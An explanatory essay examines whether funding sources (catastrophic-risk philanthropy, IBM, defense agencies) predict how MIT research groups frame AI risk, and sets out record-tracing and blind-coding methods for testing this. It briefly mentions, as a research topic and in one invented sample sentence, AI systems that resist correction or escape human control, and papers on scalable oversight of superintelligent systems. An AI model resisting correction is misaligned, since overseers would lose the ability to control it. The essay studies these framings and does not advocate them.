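# Whether funding source predicts how MIT researchers frame AI risk

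## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which is the main one, and different sponsors pay for their work. The physicist Max Tegmark leads the Tegmark AI Safety Group, which uses its home page to invite people "concerned about humanity losing control of" AI to collaborate. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the group $1 million, according to the grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). At the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the computer company IBM financed from 2017 to 2026, much of the research aimed to make IBM's own language models cheaper and more reliable. *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, a retrospective page from the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, describes fully autonomous AI as what "science fiction has long imagined" and calls estimates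 of its arrival little more than guesswork.

Do such pairings form a pattern, so that knowing who funds an MIT group lets one predict how the group will describe the risk from AI? If so, did the funding influence the description? These two questions are easy to confuse, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in keeping them separate.

### Three framings

A framing has three parts: what a paper or group presents as the main danger of AI, who it says is at risk, and what remedy it proposes. Three framings cover most of the work at MIT. The sample sentences below are invented.

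In the **existential-risk framing**, the main danger is that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In this framing, everyone is at risk, including people not yet born, and the remedy is to find a way to control very capable systems, or not to build them until one exists. A typical sentence is "A system more capable than its overseers might resist correction, and no present method would let people take control back."

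In the **trustworthy-AI framing**, the main danger is that deployed systems are unreliable, insecure or opaque. The people at risk are those who run the system or depend on its output, and the remedy is better engineering. One example is "Diagnostic models fail without warning when a hospital changes its scanner; we give a test that detects the failure before a doctor acts on it."

In the **near-term-harm framing**, the main danger is harm that AI already does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance or abuse. Papers that use this framing can usually identify the people harmed, and they often propose remedies outside the software, such as a law or a decision not to use the system at all: "The screening tool turns down older applicants more often than younger ones with the same record, and employers should stop using it until outside auditors have examined it."

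*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) divides the field differently, sorting 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into "safety" and "ethics". The ethics papers correspond fairly well to the near-term-harm framing, since they trace failures to social systems that encode old inequities and look to institutions and regulation for solutions. But the safety category includes both existential risk and robustness, so it groups engineers who test image classifiers against odd inputs with philosophers who write about extinction. Using that category in a study of MIT's sponsors would hide much of the contrast between Tallinn's money and IBM's, which lies largely within it.

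A paper can hold more than one framing because the three parts of a framing don't always match. On its home page, Tegmark's group describes the danger as loss of control, which is existential-risk language, but gives its aims as diagnosing, improving and finally guaranteeing the trustworthiness of AI systems. An engineer at IBM could share the first two aims without thinking about extinction. Tegmark connects the aims to the danger in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, where he says he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove that it was. The engineering is meant to address this larger worry, but a reader who saw only a technical paper from the group might never learn of it.

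Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group, also at MIT, combines its terms differently. Hadfield-Menell defines the group's work as making AI act in line with the values of its users and society, and the goal as "safe, beneficial, and trustworthy deployment". That description could introduce a paper in any of the three framings. MIT's AI Risk Repository is deliberately broad and catalogues risks of all kinds, so it would be a mistake to assign it a single framing.

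Roytburg and Miller checked each paper for words from a safety list and an ethics list, and 9.5% of papers matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were "mixed". That figure is weaker evidence of mixing than it seems, because a single paper with words from the other list makes an author "mixed", however many papers of one kind that author has written. Still, mixing is much more common across an author's papers than within a single paper, so a judgement about a group needs more than one of its papers.

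### Three kinds of sponsor

**Catastrophic-risk philanthropy** means private donors and foundations that fund AI work to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Tallinn is one such donor. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to My Research Connect's summary, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund aims to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and pays for technical research that makes advanced AI "more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned".

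**Companies** want research they can use. David Cox, who directs the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on IBM's side, says in MIT's *Creating AI that matters* that the joint research shapes IBM's language models and market strategy. The lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists "quantifying reliability for safety and fairness" among the research that went into IBM's products, along with savings in memory and computing. IBM also gives a commercial reason for caring about trust. Its research overview, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Trustworthy AI*, links widespread adoption to people's confidence that AI systems are safe, fair and reliable.

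**Defense agencies** want military advantage and systems that behave as intended. The Department of the Air Force and MIT run the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, whose stated mission is a US "competitive advantage in the defense and civilian sectors" and the ethical use of AI. They renewed the agreement in May 2024 for five years. The accelerator's announcement, *Accelerating Into the Future*, describes fundamental research that could improve Air Force operations and also meet broader needs of society.

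The two sponsors use much of the same vocabulary. Coefficient Giving's list includes "trustworthy", "robust" and "aligned". IBM's overview also includes "robust" and "aligned", and has "trustworthy" in its title. Only Coefficient Giving uses "controllable", and only IBM uses "fair". A professor could describe the same project to both sponsors with very few changes, so the word "trustworthy" in the resulting paper is, by itself, poor evidence of who funded it.

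A single sponsor may also ask for more than one framing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, quotes the well-known statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its 2026 round also includes a Freedom Track, on concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, on AI that would "empower the disempowered", each with $2–4 million, compared with $10–20 million for the main track. Coefficient Giving moved further from its usual focus in June 2026. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it offered $10–30 million for work on what AI means for health and wellbeing, with particular attention to people in poorer countries. A grant from that program would not count as catastrophic-risk philanthropy, even though it comes from the same organisation, because the classification depends on the grant's purpose, as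 far as that can be determined.

### How the money reaches the research

An MIT research group usually has one lead professor, the principal investigator, who applies for the grants that pay for graduate students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate), other staff and computing. The Tegmark AI Safety Group's page lists Tegmark as principal investigator, with four PhD students and one master's student. In a group that small, one large grant can determine how many people work there and what they work on.

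Students sometimes bring their own funding. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), a paper from Tegmark's group, thanks Tallinn, another individual donor and a family fund in its acknowledgement (the passage that names who paid). It also names a student fellowship and an institute that the National Science Foundation supports. The foundation, a federal science agency, belongs to none of the three kinds of sponsor.

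Unlike a single professor's group, the Watson lab funded more than 210 projects with over 150 MIT faculty members, most of whom presumably also had their own groups and other sponsors. IBM may therefore have supplied only a small part of an "IBM-funded" group's budget. In April 2026 the lab became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its scope (Sazinsky, 2026, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*).

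One paper can have sponsors of all three kinds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that try to explain how language models work inside, and shows that agreement with published human explanations is an unreliable test of such agents. Four of its eight authors are at MIT. It acknowledges the Army Research Laboratory, the Watson lab, the carmaker Hyundai, Coefficient Giving and a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Because the paper has several sponsors, one cannot ask which framing "the sponsor" predicts.

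### Prediction and causation

Suppose, all the same, that the records were clean. Take twenty imaginary groups, each with one sponsor and one framing, and suppose they fall out like this:

| Sponsor | Existential-risk framing | Trustworthy-AI framing |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk philanthropy | 10 groups | 0 groups |
| Company | 0 groups | 10 groups |

Half of the groups hold each framing, so a guess based on that alone would be right half the time, but a guess that also used the sponsor would always be right. We can write this as P(existential | philanthropy) = 1 and P(existential | company) = 0, where the bar means "given that we observe". At least four histories would produce this same table. Each starts with the same twenty professors, ten who already write about loss of control and ten who write about reliability.

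*Influence* means that the money changes what a researcher studies or how the researcher describes it. Suppose philanthropic and company sponsors divide twenty professors between them at random. Five who write about reliability get philanthropic money, and five who write about loss of control get company money. Over the next few years, these ten change their framing to match their sponsors'.

*Funder selection* means that the sponsor picks researchers who already hold the framing it prefers. All twenty professors apply to both sponsors. The philanthropy accepts only the ten who write about loss of control, the company accepts only the other ten, and no professor changes how they frame AI risk.

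*Self-selection* means that researchers apply to sponsors who already share their framing. Here both sponsors would have funded anyone, but the ten professors who worry about loss of control apply only to the philanthropy, and the other ten apply only to the company. Again, no professor's framing has changed.

A *common cause* is a third factor, such as discipline or training, that leads a researcher to both a framing and a sponsor. Ten of the professors trained among people who talk about superintelligence and know the philanthropy's staff. The other ten trained among engineers who spent their summers at the company. The professors seek funding through people they know, and neither they nor the sponsors choose each other by framing. Something like this is quite plausible in the real field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within the safety or the ethics camp. They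 describe safety research as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Some of the field's donors also come from that movement.

So a sponsor can predict a framing perfectly without having changed anyone's mind. All four histories produce the same observed table, but the influence history would differ from the other three if an outsider had assigned the sponsors by lot. Statisticians write the probability that a professor assigned to the philanthropy would use the existential framing as P(existential | do(philanthropy)), where "do" marks a value that is set from outside rather than observed. Under influence this probability is 1, because the money entirely determines the framing. Under the other three histories it is ½, the share of professors who held that framing to begin with. It is also ½ for company money, so the choice of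 sponsor has no effect.

That zero applies to each professor's framing, but selection can still change the research as a whole. A sponsor that funds only people who already agree with it still pays for their students, who write papers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation increased its giving across all causes by over 50% that year. If similar growth reached MIT groups that already worry about loss of control, MIT would publish more about loss of control even if no professor's opinion changed.

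### If a group's sponsor changed

No one assigns sponsors to researchers at random, but sponsors do change, and the four explanations predict different outcomes when that happens. For example, a philanthropy might close its AI program for reasons unrelated to an MIT group it funds, and the group would then have to look for company money.

If influence explains the match, the group's framing should change after its funding does. Papers already under way would come out much as planned, but perhaps a year or two later the group would begin to write more about reliability and less about loss of control.

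Under funder selection, companies reject the professor's applications because the framing doesn't suit them, and the group shrinks but keeps writing as before. If a company does take over the funding, the professor's framing should have shifted *before* the grant arrived.

Under self-selection, the professor's framing also does not change, but the company sends no rejection letter because the professor never applies to it and looks for a like-minded donor instead. Published papers would look the same as under funder selection. Telling the two apart requires the applications, including the failed ones, and these are seldom public.

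If a common cause explains both funding and framing, losing a sponsor does not by itself change the framing. Both should change when the underlying factor changes, for instance when a professor switches fields or a new generation of students arrives from another discipline, and neither should regularly change before the other.

The order of events is thus the most useful clue, though it can mislead. A professor who hopes for a company grant may start writing about reliability a year ahead to look like a good candidate. The new framing then appears before the money, as it would under selection, even though the prospect of money caused it. Several explanations can also hold for a single grant. A donor may choose a professor who already agrees, and the grant may then keep that professor on a subject they would otherwise have dropped.

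## Finding out who pays for a group's research

Using the order of events as evidence requires knowing who the sponsors were and when each started and stopped paying. No public record gives all of this for an MIT group. Until June 2025, MIT published a report that named outside sponsors alongside the professors they funded, but it has since withdrawn the report. The remaining records are partial, kept by donors, the government, researchers and MIT for their own purposes. They have different gaps, so a grant missing from one often appears in another.

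### Philanthropies' grant lists

Philanthropies that fund AI safety tend to publish their grants. Coefficient Giving's list, from its years as Open Philanthropy, gives each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It includes seven grants to MIT, five of them under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The focus area is worth checking because one of the other two grants paid for work on diagnosing pneumonia.

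Searching for one professor is harder because six of the seven titles describe the work without naming a researcher. The page for an individual grant sometimes names the professor. If it doesn't, one has to match the grant's subject and dates to a group's publications.

The MIT entries also omit money that reaches an MIT group through another organisation. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers, to support Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The Initiative is the official recipient, so the grant is not among the seven MIT entries. The grant page also mentions earlier support in March 2024, but the group's name is in none of the seven titles, so someone who checked only those entries would find no sign that Open Philanthropy had ever supported Hadfield-Menell's work.

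Other records may not fill this gap. An intermediary can pay directly for travel, equipment or a contractor, so the money never enters an MIT account. A paper's acknowledgments might name the Initiative, but the reader would still have to find out where the Initiative got the money. The simplest fix is to search the donor's list for the professor's surname and the group's name.

The size of the grant matters too. *Re* (Darmofal, 2026), a vice chancellor's letter to the student newspaper, gives MIT's minimum stipend for a doctoral research assistant as $51,200. At $10,000 a year, the grant would cover less than a fifth of one student's stipend. It establishes a tie between the group and the philanthropy but could hardly steer the group's research by itself.

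Private individuals don't have to publish what they fund, so an acknowledgement like the one in the paper from Tegmark's group may be the only public record of a donation.

### Federal award records

For a single professor, the National Science Foundation's award search is the easiest federal source to use. Each entry lists the principal investigator, amount, dates and a project summary. USAspending, the government's general database, also covers the defense agencies, but its entries usually list the university and not the professor. Researchers often print award numbers in their acknowledgements, so one can connect an award to a group by searching the group's papers for the number.

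MIT also publishes a yearly audit of its federal money, the *Report on the Audit of Federal Financial Assistance Programs*. In the fiscal 2024 edition, the schedule of federal research support on campus runs to about 80 pages. A separate schedule of similar length covers "passthrough" money, which reached MIT through another institution. MIT has since published the fiscal 2025 edition. The audit is useful for confirming that an award existed, but it is a poor place to start because readers need to know roughly what to look for.

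Passthrough money raises the same difficulty as the Berkeley grant. MIT's glossary of research terms distinguishes the sponsor, which pays MIT, from the "prime sponsor", which supplied the money originally. In its example, the University of Connecticut is the sponsor because it passes on money from the Department of Defense, the prime sponsor. Both can matter for framing, since the prime sponsor usually set the program's purpose and the sponsor may have chosen the MIT professor.

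### Acknowledgements in papers

Acknowledgements are the only common source that links money to a particular piece of writing, but they rarely give amounts and often don't make clear which author received which grant. Some authors thank every current sponsor in every paper, whether or not that sponsor paid for the work, and others thank no one.

Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues used this source on a large scale for *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025). They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and took the funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that gets its funding information mainly from acknowledgements. They found 78,333 funder names in these papers and the papers that cite them or are cited by them.

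One person looked up the funders that appeared most often, which made up about 5% of the names but 74% of all mentions, and counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to 216 company names. This matching can mistake a nonprofit for a company. For example, the study's own acknowledgement names the VW Foundation, an independent nonprofit with a carmaker's name.

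| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 10% |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 51% |
| No one | 19,820 | 40% |

The industry figure is a lower bound. Authors forget to name sponsors or choose not to, and Scopus makes errors when it extracts the names. When the person sorting the names could not confirm that a funder was a company, the study treated it as no funder. Companies also support research with computing, data and access to models, which acknowledgements may not mention. "No one" in the table means that the record lists no funder, but for the same reasons some of those papers surely had one. In machine learning, the field closest to much of the MIT work, 53% of papers fell into this group.

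The data end in 2022, and they omit NeurIPS, one of the most important machine-learning conferences, because the researchers could not find it in their version of Scopus. The paper is also inconsistent about when the period begins. The start date in the abstract is 1998, but the table of counts covers only "the last five years".

For research on MIT, the study's categories are a bigger limitation than its dates. Coefficient Giving and the National Science Foundation both fall under "public or nonprofit", so the study cannot separate catastrophic-risk philanthropy from ordinary government science funding. Read literally, its rule would even put an individual donor such as Tallinn with the companies. Because the three counts add up to the total, a paper with both a company and a public sponsor appears in only one row. Such a table would omit most of the funding history of the paper on interpretability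 agents by Haklay and colleagues, which has five sponsors. Reading acknowledgements is a sound method, but someone studying MIT has to record every sponsor and sort them into finer categories.

### CVs and group web pages

A professor's CV may list grants with their amounts and dates, and sometimes gifts, company awards and consulting work that no public database covers. Abdalla and Abdalla relied on CVs for *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), their study of computer science professors' ties to large technology companies. But professors decide what to include, and many CVs online are years old or list only publications.

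Many group web pages do not mention funding, and some show sponsors' logos without dates. Saved copies in the Internet Archive can show roughly when a sponsor's name appeared or disappeared. Individual students' pages often list fellowships that the group's page omits.

### MIT's own accounts

MIT publishes its research spending by type of sponsor. The fiscal 2025 figures below are the latest breakdown and come from MIT's facts page. The fiscal 2020 figures come from MIT's *Research Expenditures*. MIT's fiscal year ends on June 30.

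| Primary sponsor | 2020 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | 133.0 | 196.2 | 22.0% |
| Industry | 174.4 | 159.4 | 17.9% |
| Department of Defense | 131.8 | 128.7 | 14.4% |
| Foundations and other nonprofits | 90.0 | 109.7 | 12.3% |
| Department of Energy | 66.1 | 93.6 | 10.5% |
| National Science Foundation | 81.4 | 93.3 | 10.5% |
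| NASA | 34.8 | 38.7 | 4.3% |
| State, local and foreign governments | 20.6 | 27.8 | 3.1% |
| MIT internal | 15.6 | 23.9 | 2.7% |
| Other federal agencies | 14.2 | 20.6 | 2.3% |
| Total | 762.0 | 891.9 | 100% |

Federal agencies paid for 64% of research spending in 2025. Companies spent almost twice as much as foundations and other nonprofits in 2020, and about 45% more in 2025. The table covers all research and has no separate line for AI. The nonprofit line also combines every kind of foundation, so catastrophic-risk philanthropy is an unknown part of it.

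The table also leaves out Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's national-security research center. According to MIT's audit, direct sponsored support in fiscal 2024 was $1.3 billion for the laboratory and $707 million for the campus. Counting the laboratory as part of MIT would therefore make defense's share much larger.

Gifts and MIT's own money are harder to trace. MIT records research gifts as contributions, not research revenue. According to MIT's financial summary, donors gave $681.6 million in gifts and pledge payments in fiscal 2025, including $398.4 million for research and education programs. MIT News' *MIT releases financials and endowment figures for 2026* (2026) says the endowment allows MIT to "more than match" the campus research that outside sponsors fund. That is hard to reconcile with the table's 2.7% for "MIT internal", unless the table omits most of MIT's own spending.

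The funding mix has probably shifted since. Darmofal reported that by September 2026 campus research charged to federal grants had fallen by 16%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MIT had found other money for some laboratories and was looking for more, especially from industry and philanthropy. Groups that change sponsors because a federal grant ended are particularly useful to follow, since their views about AI did not prompt the change.

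### The records MIT closed

For a long time the best single source was the Report of Sponsored Research Activity, known as the Brown Book, which listed sponsors, the amounts they paid and the faculty who received the money. MIT's finance office deleted it from the web in early June 2025 and stopped issuing new editions, according to The Tech's *Office of the Vice President of Finance removes access to the Brown* (2025). A spokesperson told the newspaper that the removal aligned MIT's reporting with "typical practice" and that MIT still complied with federal requirements.

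MIT keeps the old volumes in its archives, in Distinctive Collections. The finance office suggested that paid researchers find out about current funding by asking their principal investigator and by checking websites and the acknowledgements in papers. Departments and laboratories must keep sponsor records for four financial years after a sponsorship ends, but do not have to publish them.

One student who objected, Skipper Lynch, pointed to a 2022 report in *Nature Climate Change* on university energy centers. It found that centers with more fossil-fuel funding, including MIT's, tended to write more favorably about natural gas than less dependent centers. Studying how funding relates to the framing of AI risk would take a very similar comparison, which depends on knowing who funded whom.

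MIT also had internal grant-tracking software, Kuali Coeus, with more detail on individual projects. Members of the MIT Coalition for Palestine, an alliance of 19 student and faculty groups, used it to trace money from Israel's Ministry of Defense. They counted more than $3.7 million since 2015, for projects that included drone swarms and underwater surveillance, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database After It Was Used to Research*. For several projects, the US Defense Department had supplied the money. MIT called it the prime sponsor and the Israeli military the sponsor, so few outsiders would have guessed the arrangement from a list of sponsors.

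Richard Solomon, a graduate student who worked on the coalition's report, told The Intercept that MIT removed access to the software after the organizers looked further into the grants. In July 2025 students found a way back in and identified more contracts, including one held by the engineering professor Markus Buehler, who withdrew from the grant after they publicized it. MIT then added further restrictions and warned that unauthorized access could lead to discipline, according to The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025). In August campus police issued a trespass order to a lecturer and former student, citing unauthorized access to data. In a letter to the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2025), Solomon dates the loss of the software to that summer, months later than the first report did, probably because MIT cut off access in stages.

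MIT's spokesperson, Sarah McDonnell, did not answer The Intercept's specific questions about the students' report, and referred instead to statements in which MIT's leaders condemned "harassment, intimidation and targeting" of particular professors. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, later said that researchers on these projects had faced "willful mischaracterizations" of their work. The chancellor's office had counted three active Israeli military contracts, worth $180,000 in total. That figure is compatible with the students' $3.7 million, which covers about a decade. Some faculty also thought the students had no claim to the information. Solomon's letter in the MIT Faculty Newsletter quotes Yossi Sheffi, an engineering professor, as arguing that students "are not entitled to detailed information on faculty projects".

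None of these statements explains why MIT restricted the software. The timing makes the students' explanation plausible, but MIT has not confirmed it. The restriction also affects people with no interest in the Israeli contracts, since the software would have been the quickest way to find out who funds an AI group.

### What each form of money lets a sponsor decide

Under a *sponsored research agreement*, a professor proposes a project and the sponsor agrees to pay for it, with a budget, an end date and usually progress reports. The sponsor's main power is to choose which proposals to fund and whether to renew them. Under MIT's open research policy, campus researchers are free to publish what they find. A company can typically read a paper some weeks before submission, to protect its confidential information or file for a patent, but it cannot veto the findings. The Intercept reported that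 MIT said research proposals are not confidential and that it does not let funders make them secret.

These rules protect a researcher's conclusions better than the choice of question. Suppose a professor wants to study whether a company's hiring software discriminates, but the company will pay only for work on making the software faster. The professor can publish all the results about speed but may never start the study of discrimination.

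A donor who makes a *gift* normally gets no promise of results and no claim on patents. The donor can still restrict the gift to a subject or to one professor's group, and MIT must follow those restrictions. Within them, a professor has more freedom than under a research agreement, although one who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep the donor happy.

Companies that join a *consortium* pay a membership fee, which usually goes into a common pool. In return they may meet researchers, hear about results early and advise on themes, but faculty typically choose the projects. A consortium's website often lists its members but rarely shows which member's fee paid for which paper. Membership should therefore count as a weaker tie than a grant to a named professor.

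When a student holds a fellowship, the sponsor chooses the student and sometimes approves a topic. The student can often take the money to any willing supervisor, so the sponsor has fairly little influence over the group. Fellowships are easy to miss because the professor never applied for them, but in a group of five students, two fellowships would support a large part of the work.

### A checklist for one group

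1. List the group's current and former members, with dates, from its web page and from saved older copies.
2. Collect the group's papers from at least five years, and copy every acknowledgement with its award numbers. Where a paper names no funder, write "none named" and not "unfunded".
3. Search philanthropies' grant lists for the professor's name, the group's name, MIT and likely intermediaries such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.
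4. Search federal databases by professor and by award number, and look for the prime sponsor behind any passthrough money.
5. Check the CVs of the professor and the students for gifts, fellowships and company awards.
6. Look the professor up in the archived Brown Books for the years they cover.
7. For each payment, record the sponsor, the prime sponsor, the form, the purpose, the amount, the start and end dates, and the place where you found it.
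8. Send the finished record to the professor and ask what is missing.

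## Classifying how a paper or group frames AI risk

The comparison requires a funding record and a judgment of how each paper frames the risk from AI. The person who makes that judgment, the coder, should follow a written rule and should not know who paid for the work.

Coders who know who funded a paper may classify the same wording differently depending on the sponsor. For example, a coder who knows that Coefficient Giving funded a paper may read the invented sentence "Models sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend" as a warning about loss of control. If IBM funded it, the same coder may read the sentence as a remark about software faults. If the sentence appeared in ten abstracts, five for each sponsor, and the coder read it this way every time, the results would show a perfect match between sponsor and framing even though the wording was identical.

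Writing the classification rule after looking at the funding is also risky. Robustness research, for instance, could reasonably go under either the existential-risk or the trustworthy-AI framing. Someone who has already seen the sponsors can try both and keep the one that correlates more strongly with funding, perhaps without noticing that this biases the result.

Medical researchers have measured a similar bias. In some trials, the people who judge whether patients improved know which treatment each patient received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), a review, found that this knowledge made treatments look better when the outcome was subjective. The effect was negligible in an analysis that pooled subjective and objective outcomes. A later meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), also found exaggerated benefits but rated the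 evidence as low certainty. Judging how a paper frames AI risk is more like rating a patient's pain than counting deaths, so a similar bias is probably a risk there too.

In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) separately classified the conclusions and sponsors of 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two investigators classified the conclusions from text that showed no title, authors, journal or sponsor, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. They excluded any article whose sponsor either of the first two already knew. Among studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue, none with only industry funding reached an unfavorable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding, a gap that the coders' expectations about sponsors can't explain.

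The same division of labor would work for AI papers, although anyone who follows the field will recognize some of the papers from Tegmark's group by their subject alone. Using coders from another field and mixing in papers from other universities would help.

### Sorting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller used a written rule for a different purpose. They wanted to know how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Their method had four steps:

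1. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security.
2. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". About 11,800 papers matched at least one.
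3. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and rejected papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442.
4. They gave each remaining paper a score based on its keywords.

The third step was necessary because the keywords produced too many false positives. In a test on 225 papers with known labels, they caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%, respectively.

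The score is a simple fraction:

score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A score of 1 makes a paper "pure safety", 0 makes it "pure ethics", and anything in between makes it "mixed". For example, an abstract that contains "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "guardrails" from the safety list and "hate speech" from the ethics list would score 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the paper would be mixed. If the abstract used "abusive text" instead of "hate speech", the score would be 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and the paper would be pure safety, even though the research and the reason for it were the same.

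By this measure, 2,874 papers (44.6%) were pure safety, 2,959 (45.9%) were pure ethics and the other 609 were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp probably overstates the division, because about half of the authors involved had mixed records. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. The three percentages are consistent if, for every 100 safety–safety links, there were 77 ethics–ethics links, 36 links between the camps and no others (177 of 213 is 83.1%). The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the mixed authors or put each of them on one side.

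Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety author and an ethics author. (Their abstract attributes this to 5% of *papers*, but the results table counts authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors, whatever their subject.

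The study does not measure funding. Roytburg and Miller write in their recommendations that their network analysis reveals a divide sustained partly by separate "funding streams". This may well be true, but the network records who wrote papers with whom and has no data on who sponsored them.

### Where the keywords fail

For a study of MIT, the main problem is that the method has no category for trustworthy AI. The phrase "trustworthy AI" is on the ethics list, while "AI robustness" and "formal verification" are on the safety list. An engineer who wants a more reliable product could therefore be classified as ethics, safety, or mixed, depending on which terms they use.

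Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, shows how much this matters. The paper argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black communities, and to test this it sorts 69,290 conference papers into four classes. "Safety" covers only highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Robustness and explanation for narrower or already deployed models have a class of their own, which is close to the trustworthy-AI framing. The comparison with Roytburg and Miller includes 1,882 papers that they had called safety:

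| Class in Silva's scheme | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| Safety, narrowly defined | 27.3% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |

Only about a quarter of the papers that one study classed as safety kept that label in the other, compared with 81.1% of the papers classed as ethics.

Even the narrow safety class is a poor stand-in for the existential-risk framing. Only 28 of its 2,182 papers deal mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Over a third are interpretability papers, which study how models work inside, and researchers do that work for many reasons. Silva found no harm of any kind described in 37% of the safety abstracts. A keyword list can't recover a motive that the authors left out, so a coder needs the option of writing "not stated".

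Conference proceedings also omit much of the work of some MIT groups. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's web page lists eight papers for 2025 and names a conference for only one. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, so they would have missed most of the group's work from that year.

### Coding the danger, the people and the remedy

A better rule classifies each part of a framing separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, did this for two of the three parts, risks and remedies. They drew up a detailed list of each, and one of them coded 3,555 papers against the lists. The coder saw only each paper's title and abstract. The papers appeared in random order, and the order of the categories changed from paper to paper.

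They found that safety and ethics papers often address the same risk for different reasons. For example, papers in both fields treat models that no one can explain as a risk. Ethics papers tend to focus on people who can't get a usable explanation of an automated decision, while safety papers tend to focus on monitoring and controlling the model. Coding only the risk would miss this difference, so the rule below also covers who is at risk.

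1. **Hide the source.** Someone other than the coder removes the authors, affiliations, acknowledgement and place of publication, leaving the title, abstract and introduction.
2. **Code the danger.** The coder copies the shortest phrase that states what could go wrong and matches it to the main danger in one of the three framings. If there is no such phrase, the code is "not stated".
3. **Code the people at risk.** Again the coder copies a phrase, such as "tenants" or "hospital patients", or writes "not stated".
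4. **Code the remedy.** The coder does the same for whatever the authors propose to do about the danger.
5. **Let the danger decide the framing.** If the authors give two dangers equal weight, the paper is mixed. If they state none, it has no framing, however suggestive the remedy.

The last step gives priority to the danger because different framings share many remedies. The other two codes are still useful, since a paper that matches a framing on all three parts is a clearer case than one that matches only on the danger.

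A group's result should be a count of its papers by framing, such as "six existential-risk, three trustworthy-AI and five not stated". A count is more informative than a single label, and repeating it for each year shows whether the framing changes after a grant.

### Three MIT papers

The examples below apply the rule to three real papers. The coder works from the abstract of the first and from only the titles of the other two, which are often all that a CV or a group's web page provides.

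*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tegmark's group, studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. It introduces such supervision as a proposed strategy "to control future superintelligent systems". The danger is therefore loss of control, and the paper falls under the existential-risk framing. It is an incomplete example because the abstract does not mention extinction or specify who would suffer, so a coder who searched for the word "extinction" would miss it.

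The other two papers are on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's list. *Video Deepfake Abuse: How Company Choices Predictably Shape Misuse Patterns* (2025) concerns a harm that people already inflict on others with AI, and its title emphasizes companies' decisions, so it is close to the near-term-harm framing. Classifying by keyword could easily give a different result, because "deepfakes" is on Roytburg and Miller's ethics list and "AI misuse" is on their safety list. An abstract with both phrases would be classified as mixed, even if it described a single danger.

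*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is closest to the trustworthy-AI framing because it describes misbehavior in large language models (LLMs) and a new training method that makes them more reliable.

| | Scalable oversight | Adversarial training | Video deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss of control over superintelligent systems | "Persistent harmful behaviors" | Abuse with fake video |
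| People at risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but abuse implies a victim |
| Remedy | Supervision by weaker AI systems | A training method | Not stated |
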